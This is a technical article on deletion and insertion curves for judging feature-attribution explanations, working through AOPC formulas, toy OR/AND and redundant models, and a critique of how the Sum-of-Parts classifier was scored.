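# Deletion curves: measuring whether a model keeps its performance when input features are removed

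## How a deletion curve is made and scored

A deletion curve plots a machine-learning model's output, or its accuracy, against the fraction of the input removed, usually starting with the parts ranked most important. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a goldfish. An experimenter blacks out a few pixels, runs the classifier again, records the new probability, and repeats this until the picture is blank. Most researchers draw the curve to check an explanation of the model's decision. If the pixels that the explanation marks as important did matter, the probability should collapse soon after they are removed. The curve also gives information about the model itself. If the classifier still gives 90% with half the picture removed, it evidently did not need that half.

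### Attribution, ranking and removal

A deletion curve tests an attribution, which is a set of scores, one for each feature of the input. A feature is whatever unit the experimenter chooses to remove, such as a pixel, a square patch of an image, a word, or one time step in a series. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an attribution as a way of dividing the credit or blame for one prediction among the input features. Dozens of methods produce such scores, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody knows the correct scores for a large neural network, so researchers need another way to choose between the methods.

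The experimenter removes features in order of their scores, from highest to lowest. A network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels needs a number in every position, so the experimenter has to put a replacement value in place of each removed feature. This can be black, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the region, random noise or, for text, a special mask token. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists more elaborate methods, including some that average the output over many possible values of the missing feature and others that train a separate model for every subset of features. A simple replacement requires only one run of the model per step, but it can produce an off-distribution input, such as a half-blacked-out photograph, that is unlike anything in the training data.

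With those pieces in place, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the intact input and note its output for the class it predicts.
2. Compute the attribution for that class and rank the features.
3. Replace the highest-ranked features, say the top 1%, with the replacement value.
4. Run the model on the altered input and record its output for the original class, even if the model now prefers another one.
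5. Replace the next 1%, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and repeat until nothing is left or until some chosen limit.
6. Plot the recorded outputs against the fraction removed.

The ranking comes from the intact input and stays fixed as features are removed. A feature that becomes important only after another is removed, which happens in models with redundancy, keeps its original rank. The right-hand end of the curve, where every feature has been removed, is the floor. It need not be zero, because a classifier must still divide its probability among the classes, even for an all-black image.

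### From pixel flipping to RISE

The procedure goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues checked its scores by pixel flipping on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Flipping a pixel meant multiplying its value by −1, which turned white (−1) into black (1) and black into white. The network's score for the correct digit fell fast when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but slowly when they began with pixels whose scores were close to zero.

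Bach and colleagues rejected the alternative of checking whether the high scores lay on the strokes of the digit, because blank paper can be evidence too. The open left side of a 3, for example, separates it from an 8. Flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels of a 3 turned it into an 8. This supports their point about blank paper, but it also means that flipping adds the opposite information as well as removing the original.

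Pixels in a colour photograph have no natural opposite, so Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015, published in an IEEE journal in 2017). They called the process region perturbation. They removed the first 100 squares in each ranking, or 15.7% of the image, repeated this ten times to even out the randomness, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. LRP scored best on all three. Several members of the team had invented LRP, but they argued that the test gave it no special advantage because it assumes only that a good attribution ranks the relevant regions first.

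Samek and colleagues measured the area above the curve. A year later, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) used the area under the curve, averaged over many images, with lower values being better. Most later work cites the version that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in *RISE* (2018). RISE is an attribution method that covers an image with thousands of random masks and scores a pixel highly if the class probability tends to be high when that pixel is visible. To compare RISE with other methods, Petsiuk and colleagues defined two metrics. For deletion, they set pixels to zero, most important first, and took the area under the probability curve. A sharp drop, and so a small area, in their words "means a good explanation". For insertion, they started from a heavily blurred copy and restored the original pixels in the same order, so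 a larger area was better.

The method has since acquired more names. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) treats word deletion in text, top-k ablation and the RISE metrics as variations on pixel flipping. The measure is still in use and has also become a training target. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a network to produce attributions that directly maximise the area under the insertion curve.

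### The deletion score and the AOPC

Write f(0) for the model's output on the intact input, f(k) for its output after k removal steps, and f(L) for its output after the last one. The deletion score is the area under the straight lines that join these points, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1:

Deletion score = [ ½f(0) + f(1) + f(2) + … + f(L−1) + ½f(L) ] / L

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop from the original output. Samek and colleagues count the starting point, where the drop is zero, as one of the terms:

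AOPC = [ (f(0) − f(0)) + (f(0) − f(1)) + … + (f(0) − f(L)) ] / (L + 1)

Suppose an experimenter removes an input's four features one at a time. A good ranking of the features has a low deletion score and a high AOPC.

| Fraction removed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original class | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Drop from the start | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

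The deletion score is (0.45 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 4 = 0.3625. The drops add up to 2.55, so the AOPC is 2.55 / 5 = 0.51.

If both measures cover the same removal steps, either one follows from the other. Let m be the midpoint between the first and last outputs, here (0.90 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.50. Then:

AOPC = f(0) − deletion score + (deletion score − m) / (L + 1)

In the example, this gives 0.90 − 0.3625 − 0.0275 = 0.51, the expected value. The last term shrinks as the steps get finer, and with a hundred steps or more, the AOPC is close to f(0) minus the deletion score. The conversion fails if one study stops after removing 15.7% of the image and the other removes all of it.

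Definitions also differ between papers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, leave out the starting point and divide by the number of features, so the same five outputs give 2.55 / 4 = 0.64. The gap between the two definitions is large with four steps but falls to 1% with a hundred.

The starting output causes more trouble. If every probability in the table were halved, as if a less confident model had produced a curve of the same shape, the deletion score would fall to 0.18, which looks like an improvement, while the AOPC would fall to 0.255, which looks like a deterioration. The two measures can therefore rank two models' explanations in opposite orders, even though each converts exactly into the other. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) divides each curve by its highest value before taking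 the area, which would give both versions of the example a score of 0.40.

### What goes on the vertical axis

Petsiuk and colleagues plot a probability, which keeps every deletion score between 0 and 1 but can hide a loss of evidence. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are two classes, and the right one has a logit of 8 and the other a logit of 0, the probability of the right class is 0.9997. If removing features lowers the logit of 8 to 4, the probability is still 0.98. A curve that plots the logit would fall by half, but one that plots the probability would barely drop.

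Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, use logits. Logits have no fixed range, so areas from different networks are not on the same scale. The logit of one class also doesn't show how the other classes score. Gevaert and colleagues point out that removing features can barely change the output for the original class yet push another class above it, so the prediction changes while the curve stays flat. They therefore also report the smallest number of top-ranked features whose removal changes the predicted class.

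Accuracy reflects changes in the model's answer but not in its confidence. It also needs labelled data and a whole test set, because the answer for a single input is either right or wrong, so its curve only jumps between 0 and 1. If the axis shows error or loss, a good ranking makes the curve rise, and a larger area is better. For models that predict a quantity instead of a class, an output of zero may have no special meaning. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) therefore measures the area between the curve and a straight line joining its two ends. In the example above, the area under that line is 0.50, so the area between it and the deletion curve is 0.1375.

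Most published curves are averages over a test set. As long as every input has the same removal steps, the area under the average curve equals the average of the individual areas, so averaging does not change the score. But it can badly distort the shape. Suppose ten images each lose their whole score at a single step, the first after 10% of the pixels are removed, the second after 20%, and so on. Their average curve falls in steady steps, which a reader could easily mistake for the model losing confidence gradually on each image.

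### Removal orders, and how insertion fits in

"Deletion" means removing the most important features first, unless a study states otherwise. When the least important features are removed first, a good ranking should keep the output near its original value until towards the end. Edin and colleagues follow the convention in text research of calling the AOPC comprehensiveness for most-important-first removal and sufficiency for least-important-first removal, where a lower sufficiency value is better. Samek and colleagues also proposed measuring the area between the two curves, where a larger area is better.

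Deleting features in random order, ignoring the attribution, gives a baseline for the deletion curve. Almost any model fails once enough of its input is removed, so a falling curve is weak evidence unless it falls faster than it would by chance. On one of the three photograph collections, Samek and colleagues found that attributions based on the gradient of the output did worse than random ordering. For a purely additive model, where each feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* shows that the average area under the curve for random orders equals the area under the straight line. If the example's model were additive, its score of 0.3625 would compare with a chance level of 0.50. When features interact, the straight line may not match the random average, so the experimenter has to run the random orders.

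Insertion is the reverse of least-important-first deletion, but not of most-important-first deletion. The table uses four features, A, B, C and D, in order of importance, and lists which are present at each stage. The deletion columns run from top to bottom and the insertion column from bottom to top.

| Features present | Deletion, most important first | Deletion, least important first | Insertion, most important first |
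|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A B C D | A B C D | A B C D |
| 3 | B C D | A B C | A B C |
| 2 | C D | A B | A B |
| 1 | D | A | A |
| 0 | none | none | none |

Gevaert and colleagues note that inserting the k most important of d features produces the same input as removing the d − k least important. If the replacement value is the same, the insertion curve and the least-important-first deletion curve are mirror images with equal areas. Most-important-first deletion shares only the two end points with them. In between, it runs the model on different inputs, so an insertion score does not limit the most-important-first score. According to the online catalogue of explanation metrics kept by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), most-important-first deletion checks whether the highlighted features were necessary for the prediction, and insertion checks whether they are sufficient.

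The RISE metrics do not satisfy the condition about replacement values. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with black but insert pixels into a blurred image. They do this because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, while hard-edged shapes on a blank canvas can suggest objects that are not there. Møller and colleagues' result that the insertion and deletion areas add up to 1 under a single replacement value can also cause confusion. Their deletion formula keeps the top-ranked features until last and plots one minus the similarity to the original output. The result holds for that definition but not for the RISE deletion score.

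### Only the ranking counts

The experimenter uses the attribution only to sort the features, so only the order of the scores affects the curve. Scores of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 produce the same curve as scores of 0.28, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.22, although one feature dominates the first set and all four are nearly equal in the second. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this by rescaling a real attribution for a photograph of a bird into four maps, from diffuse to tightly focused, without changing the order of the pixels. The maps looked quite different but had identical deletion and insertion scores.

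They also tried a measure that uses the sizes of the scores: the correlation between each region's score and the drop in output when that region is removed. Among five attribution methods applied to one network, RISE had the highest correlation, at 0.57, but three of the other four had better deletion scores. A method can therefore be comparatively good at estimating how much each region contributes but comparatively poor at ranking the regions, and the deletion score depends only on the ranking.

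### Two questions put to one curve

People use deletion curves to test whether a ranking is right and whether the model's prediction depends on a few features or many. A steep early drop, well below the random-order curve, is evidence that replacing a small set of features is enough to ruin the prediction and that the ranking puts such a set first. A flat curve is ambiguous. The ranking may not put the important features first, or there may be no such small set because the evidence is spread out or redundant.

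When comparing rankings, keeping the model, the inputs and the replacement value fixed removes most of this problem, because only the order of removal differs. The problem returns when comparing models. Edin and colleagues show that two linear models, each with a perfectly correct attribution, get different scores simply because one relies on fewer features. The type of image also matters. Samek and colleagues found a much smaller advantage over random ordering on pictures of cluttered scenes than on pictures of objects, which they attributed to scenes containing evidence almost everywhere.

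The original RISE results show how easily the two questions are confused. Petsiuk and colleagues scored four methods on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the older VGG16. The methods were RISE; LIME, which fits a simple model around one input; Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network; and a sliding window that covers one square at a time.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG16 |
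|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |

Within each column the model stays the same, and RISE has the best score in all four. VGG16 has a lower, and therefore "better", deletion score than ResNet-50 under every method. Petsiuk and colleagues' remark that the values were better for ResNet-50, which they said made sense because it is the better classifier, is therefore true only for insertion. One possible reason for the difference is that VGG16 was less confident to begin with, which would lower the areas under both of its curves even if the explanations were equally good.

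## Four small models whose curves can be computed by hand

When a model has four inputs and a one-line formula, anyone can check which features matter, so nobody can blame a flat deletion curve on a bad ranking. Edin and colleagues use four such models to show how much of the score comes from the model itself. Each takes four features, x1 to x4, with values of 1 (present) or 0 (removed), and outputs 1 when every feature is present and 0 when none is.

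### Two additive models

Two of the models are weighted sums:

- Broad model: 0.2·x1 + 0.3·x2 + 0.1·x3 + 0.4·x4
- Narrow model: 0.0·x1 + 0.1·x2 + 0.7·x3 + 0.2·x4

Each feature adds its weight regardless of the other features, so the weights are a correct attribution. Removing the features in order of weight takes the broad model from 1 to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The drops from 1 are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Their average is 0.75, which is the AOPC as Edin and colleagues define it. The narrow model goes to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.90.

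The narrow model scores better only because it puts 70% of its weight on one feature. Depending on few features may be a good property in a model, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately, using the entropy of the attribution scores. Entropy is higher when the scores are more evenly spread, and its maximum for four features is 2 bits. The entropy is 1.85 bits for the broad model and 1.16 bits for the narrow model.

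### An OR model and an AND model

The other two models combine features in pairs:

- OR model: 0.7·(x1 OR x2) + 0.3·(x3 OR x4)
- AND model: 0.7·(x1 AND x2) + 0.3·(x3 AND x4)

An OR pair keeps its full value while at least one member is present, whereas an AND pair loses all of its value as soon as one member is removed. These models have no weights to read off, so Edin and colleagues tried every possible removal order and kept the best and worst scores. The table gives each model's output under its best order.

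| Features removed | Broad | Narrow | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best AOPC | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.925 |
| Worst AOPC | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.65 |

The OR curve is flat in two places. Removing x1 changes nothing because x2 keeps the first pair true, and removing x3 changes nothing because x4 keeps the second pair true. The AND curve is flat only at the bottom, where it can't fall any further.

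The bottom two rows make comparisons between models look hopeless. The worst possible ranking for the AND model scores 0.65, which is better than the best possible ranking for the OR model. (Edin and colleagues' remedy, normalised AOPC, rescales each score between the model's own worst and best.)

For the OR model, it is best to remove both features of one pair before starting on the next, but for the AND model it is better to remove one feature from each pair first, since the second member of a broken pair is already useless. This is a problem for Shapley values, a popular attribution that averages the effect of adding a feature over all possible orders. Both models have Shapley values of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, even though their curves differ. Removing features in order of these values gives the OR model its best AOPC of 0.60, but gives the AND model only 0.85, because removing x2 second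 has no further effect.

### Three groups of evidence

The evidence in a photograph usually comes in groups of features. For example, three models might classify a picture of a dog in which the face, the coat and the tail each take up a third of the pixels.

The first classifier is redundant. Any one group alone gives an output of 0.8, which is a shortfall of 0.2 from 1. The shortfalls multiply, so with k groups left the output is 1 − 0.2^k. The second classifier is additive. With all groups present, it has the same output as the first, and each group contributes a third of that output. The third classifier uses only the face.

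| Groups removed | Redundant | Additive | Face only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.661 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0.331 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deletion score | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The ranking is correct in all three cases. In the first two models the groups are interchangeable, so any order is correct, and in the third the face is ranked first. Judging the explanations by their deletion scores would still make the first look terrible and the third excellent.

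The redundant model loses 0.032 with the first group, 0.16 with the second and 0.8 with the third. Each loss is five times the one before, so most of the drop comes at the end, when the last group that can support the prediction by itself breaks. The additive model loses 0.331 each time, which gives a steady slope. With ten groups instead of three, the gap would be wider, with deletion scores of 0.925, 0.50 and 0.05.

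A model can be more or less redundant. If each group alone gave only 0.3, the redundant model's output would fall from 0.657 to 0.51, 0.3 and then 0, much closer to a straight line. As a share of the starting output, the area under the curve would be 0.58, compared with 0.76 for the stronger groups and 0.50 for an additive model.

Each step in the table removes a whole group. When the experimenter removes smaller pieces, the timing of the drop also depends on how much damage a group can take. Suppose each of the three groups has ten features and fails as soon as it loses one. An order that takes one feature from each group brings the output to zero after three of the thirty removals, for a deletion score of 0.08. An order that finishes one group before starting the next leaves the third group intact until the 21st removal, for a score of 0.60. All thirty features play the same role, so any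 attribution that scores such features equally leaves them tied, and the result depends on how the software breaks ties. Redundancy therefore flattens the curve only if the chosen order reaches the last working group late.

An additive model can also produce nearly the same curve as the redundant one, because the probability can barely change when evidence is lost. If each of the three groups adds 1.61 to the logit of the right class, and the only other class stays at 0, removing the groups one at a time lowers the probability from 0.992 to 0.961, 0.833 and 0.5, while the logit falls in equal steps.

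### Removing features one at a time, and together

Features interact if the effect of removing one depends on which others are present. Two features are redundant if removing both lowers performance by more than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The opposite interaction, which *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations* (2021) calls synergy, occurs when each feature needs the other, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum. The table compares three ways in which x1 and x2 could contribute 0.7 together.

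| Pair | Loss from removing x1 | Loss from removing x2 | Sum | Loss from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (redundant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Additive, 0.35 each | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| AND (synergistic) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Single removals from the OR model produce four zeros, as they would for a model that ignores its input, so they cannot distinguish the two models. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this to an old puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the other still breaks the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause.

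Removing both features reveals the dependence, but the test has to remove every backup. In the dog example, the redundant model loses 0.032 when one group is removed and 0.192 when two are removed, which is more than twice as much but still looks minor. Only removing all three shows that the prediction depends on them.

Checking every set of features becomes impossible as the number of features grows. A 224 by 224 pixel image has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and far more triples. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, which removes the feature with the largest effect and then measures the remaining ones again. This helps, but on the OR model all four features tie at zero in the first round. If the search starts with x3, it removes x4 next and the more valuable pair last, which gives an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60.

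In a deletion curve, features that have been removed stay out as more are removed, so the curve measures joint removals. It can therefore reveal redundancy that removing each feature on its own would miss, but only within the sets of features that the ranking groups together.

Testing each feature twice, by adding it alone to an empty input and removing it alone from the full one, is a quicker check that takes only two runs per feature. Adding x1 to an empty input raises the output by 0.7 in the OR model but doesn't change it in the AND model. In the redundant dog classifier, adding a group first raises the output by 0.8, while removing it first lowers the output by 0.032. A much larger effect from adding than from removing is a sign of redundancy. The check doesn't identify which features are redundant with each other, though, and an almost empty input may be far off-distribution.

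Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the same idea to connections between components inside language models. They corrupt parts of a normal run, which resembles deletion, and restore parts of a corrupted run, which resembles insertion. They prove that both methods find complete additive combinations, but only corruption finds complete AND combinations and only restoration finds complete OR combinations. They can therefore sort the connections into these three types by comparing the two sets of results. In their experiments, OR combinations typically linked backup paths for the same function, and AND combinations often linked paths for different functions that were all necessary.

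### Does this happen in trained networks?

Exact OR behaviour may be rare. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found backup components in language models that take over when others fail, but had not yet found causes that act at the same time and are each sufficient on their own. When an effect has several causes, they usually add up at least partly, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Chen and colleagues' later results suggest that OR-like combinations do occur, although their method requires choosing how small an effect counts as none.

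A trained network can be made to behave this way. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes an optimisation that generates two input patterns for a network. Either pattern alone produces the target output, and removing one while the other is present changes nothing. Because these inputs are designed for the purpose, this is a weaker result than finding the same behaviour in ordinary photographs.

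A handwritten zero gives a less extreme example. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, removed its pixels in the orders given by two attribution methods. Occlusion scores each pixel by how much the output drops when that pixel alone is removed. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the output as the input changes from blank to its actual values, and it gave high scores to the empty middle of the zero. Occlusion changed the output faster at first, but the curves crossed after about 20 pixels, and Integrated Gradients then had the larger effect. Ancona and colleagues suggest that each pixel in the middle matters little while its neighbours are present, but that removing several together lowers the output.

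Substitutes are more obvious in text. In *Explanations of Black-Box Models based on Directional Feature Interactions*, Masoomi, Hill and colleagues (2023) examined a classifier's prediction for the review "The movie is the worst; surprisingly awful". Once either "worst" or "awful" was present, the other had no further influence. The relation can also run one way, as when "worst" cancelled the influence of "surprisingly" but not the reverse. To test groups of substitutes, they masked randomly chosen members until only one remained, and accuracy barely changed.

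That test must also remove the last member of the group. By their definition, two features are mutually redundant if neither has any influence once the other is present, so "The" and "movie", which never had any influence, also qualify. Masking those words wouldn't lower accuracy either. If accuracy still holds after the last member is removed, either the group was irrelevant or other features in the input carry the same information.

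### Why no list of scores fits an OR model

A better attribution might describe redundancy correctly. Ancona and colleagues give the name Sensitivity-n to the natural requirement that the scores of every set of n features should add up to the drop from removing that set. An ideal attribution would satisfy this for every n.

Edin and colleagues point out that this is impossible for a model that outputs 1 if x1 OR x2 is present. Let the two scores be e1 and e2.

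1. Removing x1 alone changes nothing, so e1 = 0.
2. Removing x2 alone changes nothing, so e2 = 0.
3. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so e1 + e2 = 1.

The first two lines contradict the third, so no pair of scores satisfies all three. The total error over the three removals is |e1| + |e2| + |1 − e1 − e2|, which is at least 1. Setting both scores to 0 puts all of this error on the joint removal, while using the Shapley values of 0.5 and 0.5 splits it equally between the two single removals.

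An AND model has the same problem, since the scores would have to satisfy e1 = 1, e2 = 1 and e1 + e2 = 1. In general, scores can match the losses from all single and joint removals only if every joint loss is the sum of the separate losses, meaning that the model is additive around that input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the five attribution methods they study satisfy the requirement for every n only when the model behaves linearly. They also measured the correlation between summed scores and actual drops for random sets of features. For occlusion, the correlation declined as the sets grew in all their experiments.

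Scoring groups as well as single features removes the contradiction. Suppose x1 and x2 each have a score of 1, the pair has a score of −1, and a score is lost when any feature it covers is missing. Removing x1 then loses 1 − 1 = 0, and removing both loses 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for polynomials, with one group for each term. However, the explanation is longer and doesn't provide the single ranking of features that a deletion curve needs.

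### Redundancy in the data and in the model

The word "redundant" can also describe a dataset, and that is easy to confuse with what a deletion curve measures. Masoomi, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, give a definition based on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A feature X is redundant for predicting Y, given some other features Z, if

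I(X; Y) ≠ 0 and I(X; Y | Z) = 0.

X is informative by itself but adds nothing once Z is known. For example, if x1 and x2 are always identical and the label equals both, x1 carries 1 bit about the label by itself and 0 bits once x2 is known. In an example of pure synergy, x1 and x2 are independent coin flips and the label is 1 only if they differ, so x1 carries 0 bits by itself and 1 bit once x2 is known.

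In the first dataset, x1 and x2 are copies, so the functions "x1 OR x2" and "x1 AND x2" give the same answer on every example, and the data can't determine which one a model learns. By the definition above, x1 is redundant in both cases. But setting x1 to 0 leaves the OR model's answers unchanged and makes the AND model output 0 on every example. Duplicate information in the data therefore makes it possible for a model to be robust to deletion but doesn't guarantee it.

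The reverse also happens. When the OR model's inputs are independent coin flips, x1 is no longer redundant by the information-theoretic definition, since it carries 0.31 bits about the output by itself and 0.5 bits once x2 is known. But on an input where both features are present, removing either one doesn't change the output. A flat deletion curve is therefore evidence about how one model responds on the inputs tested, and it doesn't show that the features are correlated in the data.

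To study the data, researchers can remove a feature and train a new model, but removing one feature at a time is misleading here too. Two perfectly correlated features would both look unimportant, however predictive they are, because the retrained model can use the other (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*). Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, call this the compensation effect and derive its size for linear models. If two features have variance 1, coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, removing either one and retraining raises the mean squared error by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the two single tests add up to 0.38. Removing both raises it by 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, ten times that sum. Hooker and Mentch call removing or scrambling pairs of features together and then retraining the "most reliable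 diagnostic that we know of" for this effect.

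## An image classifier that predicts from several groups of patches

Sum-of-Parts (SOP) is a trained classifier with a structure similar to that of the dog classifiers above. It makes a separate prediction from each of several groups of features and adds the predictions together. You et al. found that SOP sometimes scored badly on deletion, which they attribute to a flaw in the test. They argue that when one group loses information, another can compensate, so the output falls slowly even if the explanation is accurate. Deletion scores do favour models that rely on few features, but it is much less clear whether SOP's groups compensate for one another.

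### From patches to a prediction

For photographs, You and colleagues built SOP around a Vision Transformer, a network that divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 square patches. They call this network the backbone and keep it frozen, training only a group generator and a group selector.

1. The group generator takes in the whole image and computes attention scores, which measure how relevant every patch is to one chosen patch. Each chosen patch gives one candidate group, and SOP uses up to 20 of them, spaced evenly over the image.
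2. In each group, SOP keeps the 20% of patches with the highest scores, or about 39 patches, and sets the rest of the image to zero.
3. The backbone runs once on each of these masked images and produces a logit for every class.
4. The group selector gives each group a weight. The weights add up to 1, and many are exactly zero.
5. SOP multiplies each group's logit by its weight and adds the results.

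For any one class, with weights c and logits y, the final logit is

y = c₁y₁ + c₂y₂ + … + c₂₀y₂₀.

The training data doesn't label the correct groups, so SOP has to learn them from the class labels alone. The 20% cut-off makes this harder because it either includes or excludes each patch, so a small change in a patch's score usually has no effect on the prediction. During training, SOP therefore multiplies each group's logit by the attention on its chosen patches minus the attention on all the others. If a group helps the prediction, training increases the attention on its patches.

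Predicting from fragments lowers accuracy. On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlines drawn around the objects, SOP had an error rate of 0.267, compared with 0.097 for the backbone on intact images. It still did better than the 14 other methods tested. Eleven of these were ordinary attribution methods that You and colleagues converted into classifiers by passing only the top-ranked 20% of features to a model. The best of them, based on SHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values), had an error rate of 0.306 with a single group.

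You and colleagues also tried SOP with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 groups. Accuracy levelled off at five, and using only two raised the error rate by 6 percentage points. Groups beyond the fifth therefore add little, possibly because they repeat the evidence in the first five or because the selector gives them no weight. You and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new model for each number of groups. If they did, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a trained model loses a group it learned to use.

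SOP explains a prediction by listing the groups and their weights. You et al. call this explanation faithful by construction because the groups' weighted predictions add up exactly to the output. This guarantee covers only whole groups. It doesn't explain how the backbone gets from 39 patches to a logit, or show that the attention scores rank the patches within a group correctly.

### Shrinking every group at once

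An ordinary deletion test needs a single ranking of the features, which SOP doesn't have. A patch can belong to several groups with different weights, and the group weights don't determine which of a group's 39 patches to remove first. You et al. therefore adapt the test by shrinking all the groups together in steps of 10% of the image.

Two steps of that size would empty a group, since a group normally holds only 20% of the image. The procedure makes more sense if every group starts as the whole image, which also fits how the paper expresses each output as a percentage of the output on the full input. All the groups would then be identical at the start, and SOP would give the same prediction as its backbone. As the groups shrink, each would keep a different selection of patches.

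This changes the meaning of the horizontal axis. Ordinary deletion removes a patch from the model's input entirely, but here a patch dropped from one group can still reach the backbone through another. The amount of the image that no longer reaches the backbone depends on how similar the groups are, as the table shows for five groups with non-zero weights.

| Share of the image dropped by each group | Missing from all five, identical rankings | Missing from all five, unrelated rankings | Missing from all five, rankings as different as possible |
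|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the groups' rankings are unrelated, two thirds of the image is still in use when every group has shrunk to 20%. If the curve fell slowly, that would be partly because the test had removed very little of the image.

On ImageNet-S, the groups are probably closer to identical than to unrelated. You et al. used a single attention module (a "head") for these images and observed that groups from the same head are similar. The groups also tend to cover the object. Their average overlap with it was 0.63, measured as the area shared by the group and the object divided by the total area they cover together. If two groups on the same photograph both had that overlap, they would have to share at least 16 of their 39 patches, whatever the size of the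 object. Many patches can therefore contribute to the prediction through more than one group, though similar groups will also tend to drop the same patch at about the same time.

Removed patches can also affect the prediction in a second, smaller way if the group generator still has the intact image during the test. The generator computes its scores from the whole image, so a patch can influence which groups SOP uses without being in any of them. You et al. checked whether the shapes of the groups reveal the class by training other networks to predict it from the masks alone. A convolutional network did no better than chance, at 0.10%. A simple linear model reached 2.62%, so the shapes carry a little information, but not enough to sustain a high curve.

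An earlier version of the test, in *Sum-of-Parts Models* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023), didn't have the first problem. It removed whole groups from the image one after another. If two groups overlapped, the second step removed only the patches that were still there, so no deleted patch could return through another group. But each group in that model covered about 60% of the image, so the first step typically removed more than half of it. The test also used SOP's groups to score every other method, which probably favoured SOP.

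### Which patches leave first?

For insertion, You and colleagues grow each group by adding the patches with the highest attention scores first. For deletion, they say only that they shrink the groups with a similar procedure. If shrinking reverses growing, it removes the least important patches first. The deletion curve would then mirror the insertion curve, and the areas under the two curves would be equal.

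Results on CosmoGrid fit this prediction closely. CosmoGrid consists of simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which a network estimates two physical quantities. For each of the ten converted methods tested there, the insertion and deletion scores match to three decimal places, and so do their margins of error. The score is an error, so lower is better for insertion and higher is better for deletion. Archipelago, a method for finding interacting features, therefore has the worst insertion score and the best deletion score, both 0.036.

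Ten exact matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the deletion run repeated the insertion run, or somebody copied one column of results into the other.

Neither explanation accounts for the other results. SOP's own CosmoGrid scores differ, at 0.020 for insertion and 0.027 for deletion, although retracing the same groups with the same rules should have made them equal too. On ImageNet, the converted version of LIME scored 0.859 for insertion and 0.476 for deletion. You and colleagues made one extra change to deletion, recording a value of 1 whenever the prediction was wrong, but this would normally raise the deletion score, so it can't explain why the score is so much lower. The removal order on ImageNet must have been different, probably most-important-first.

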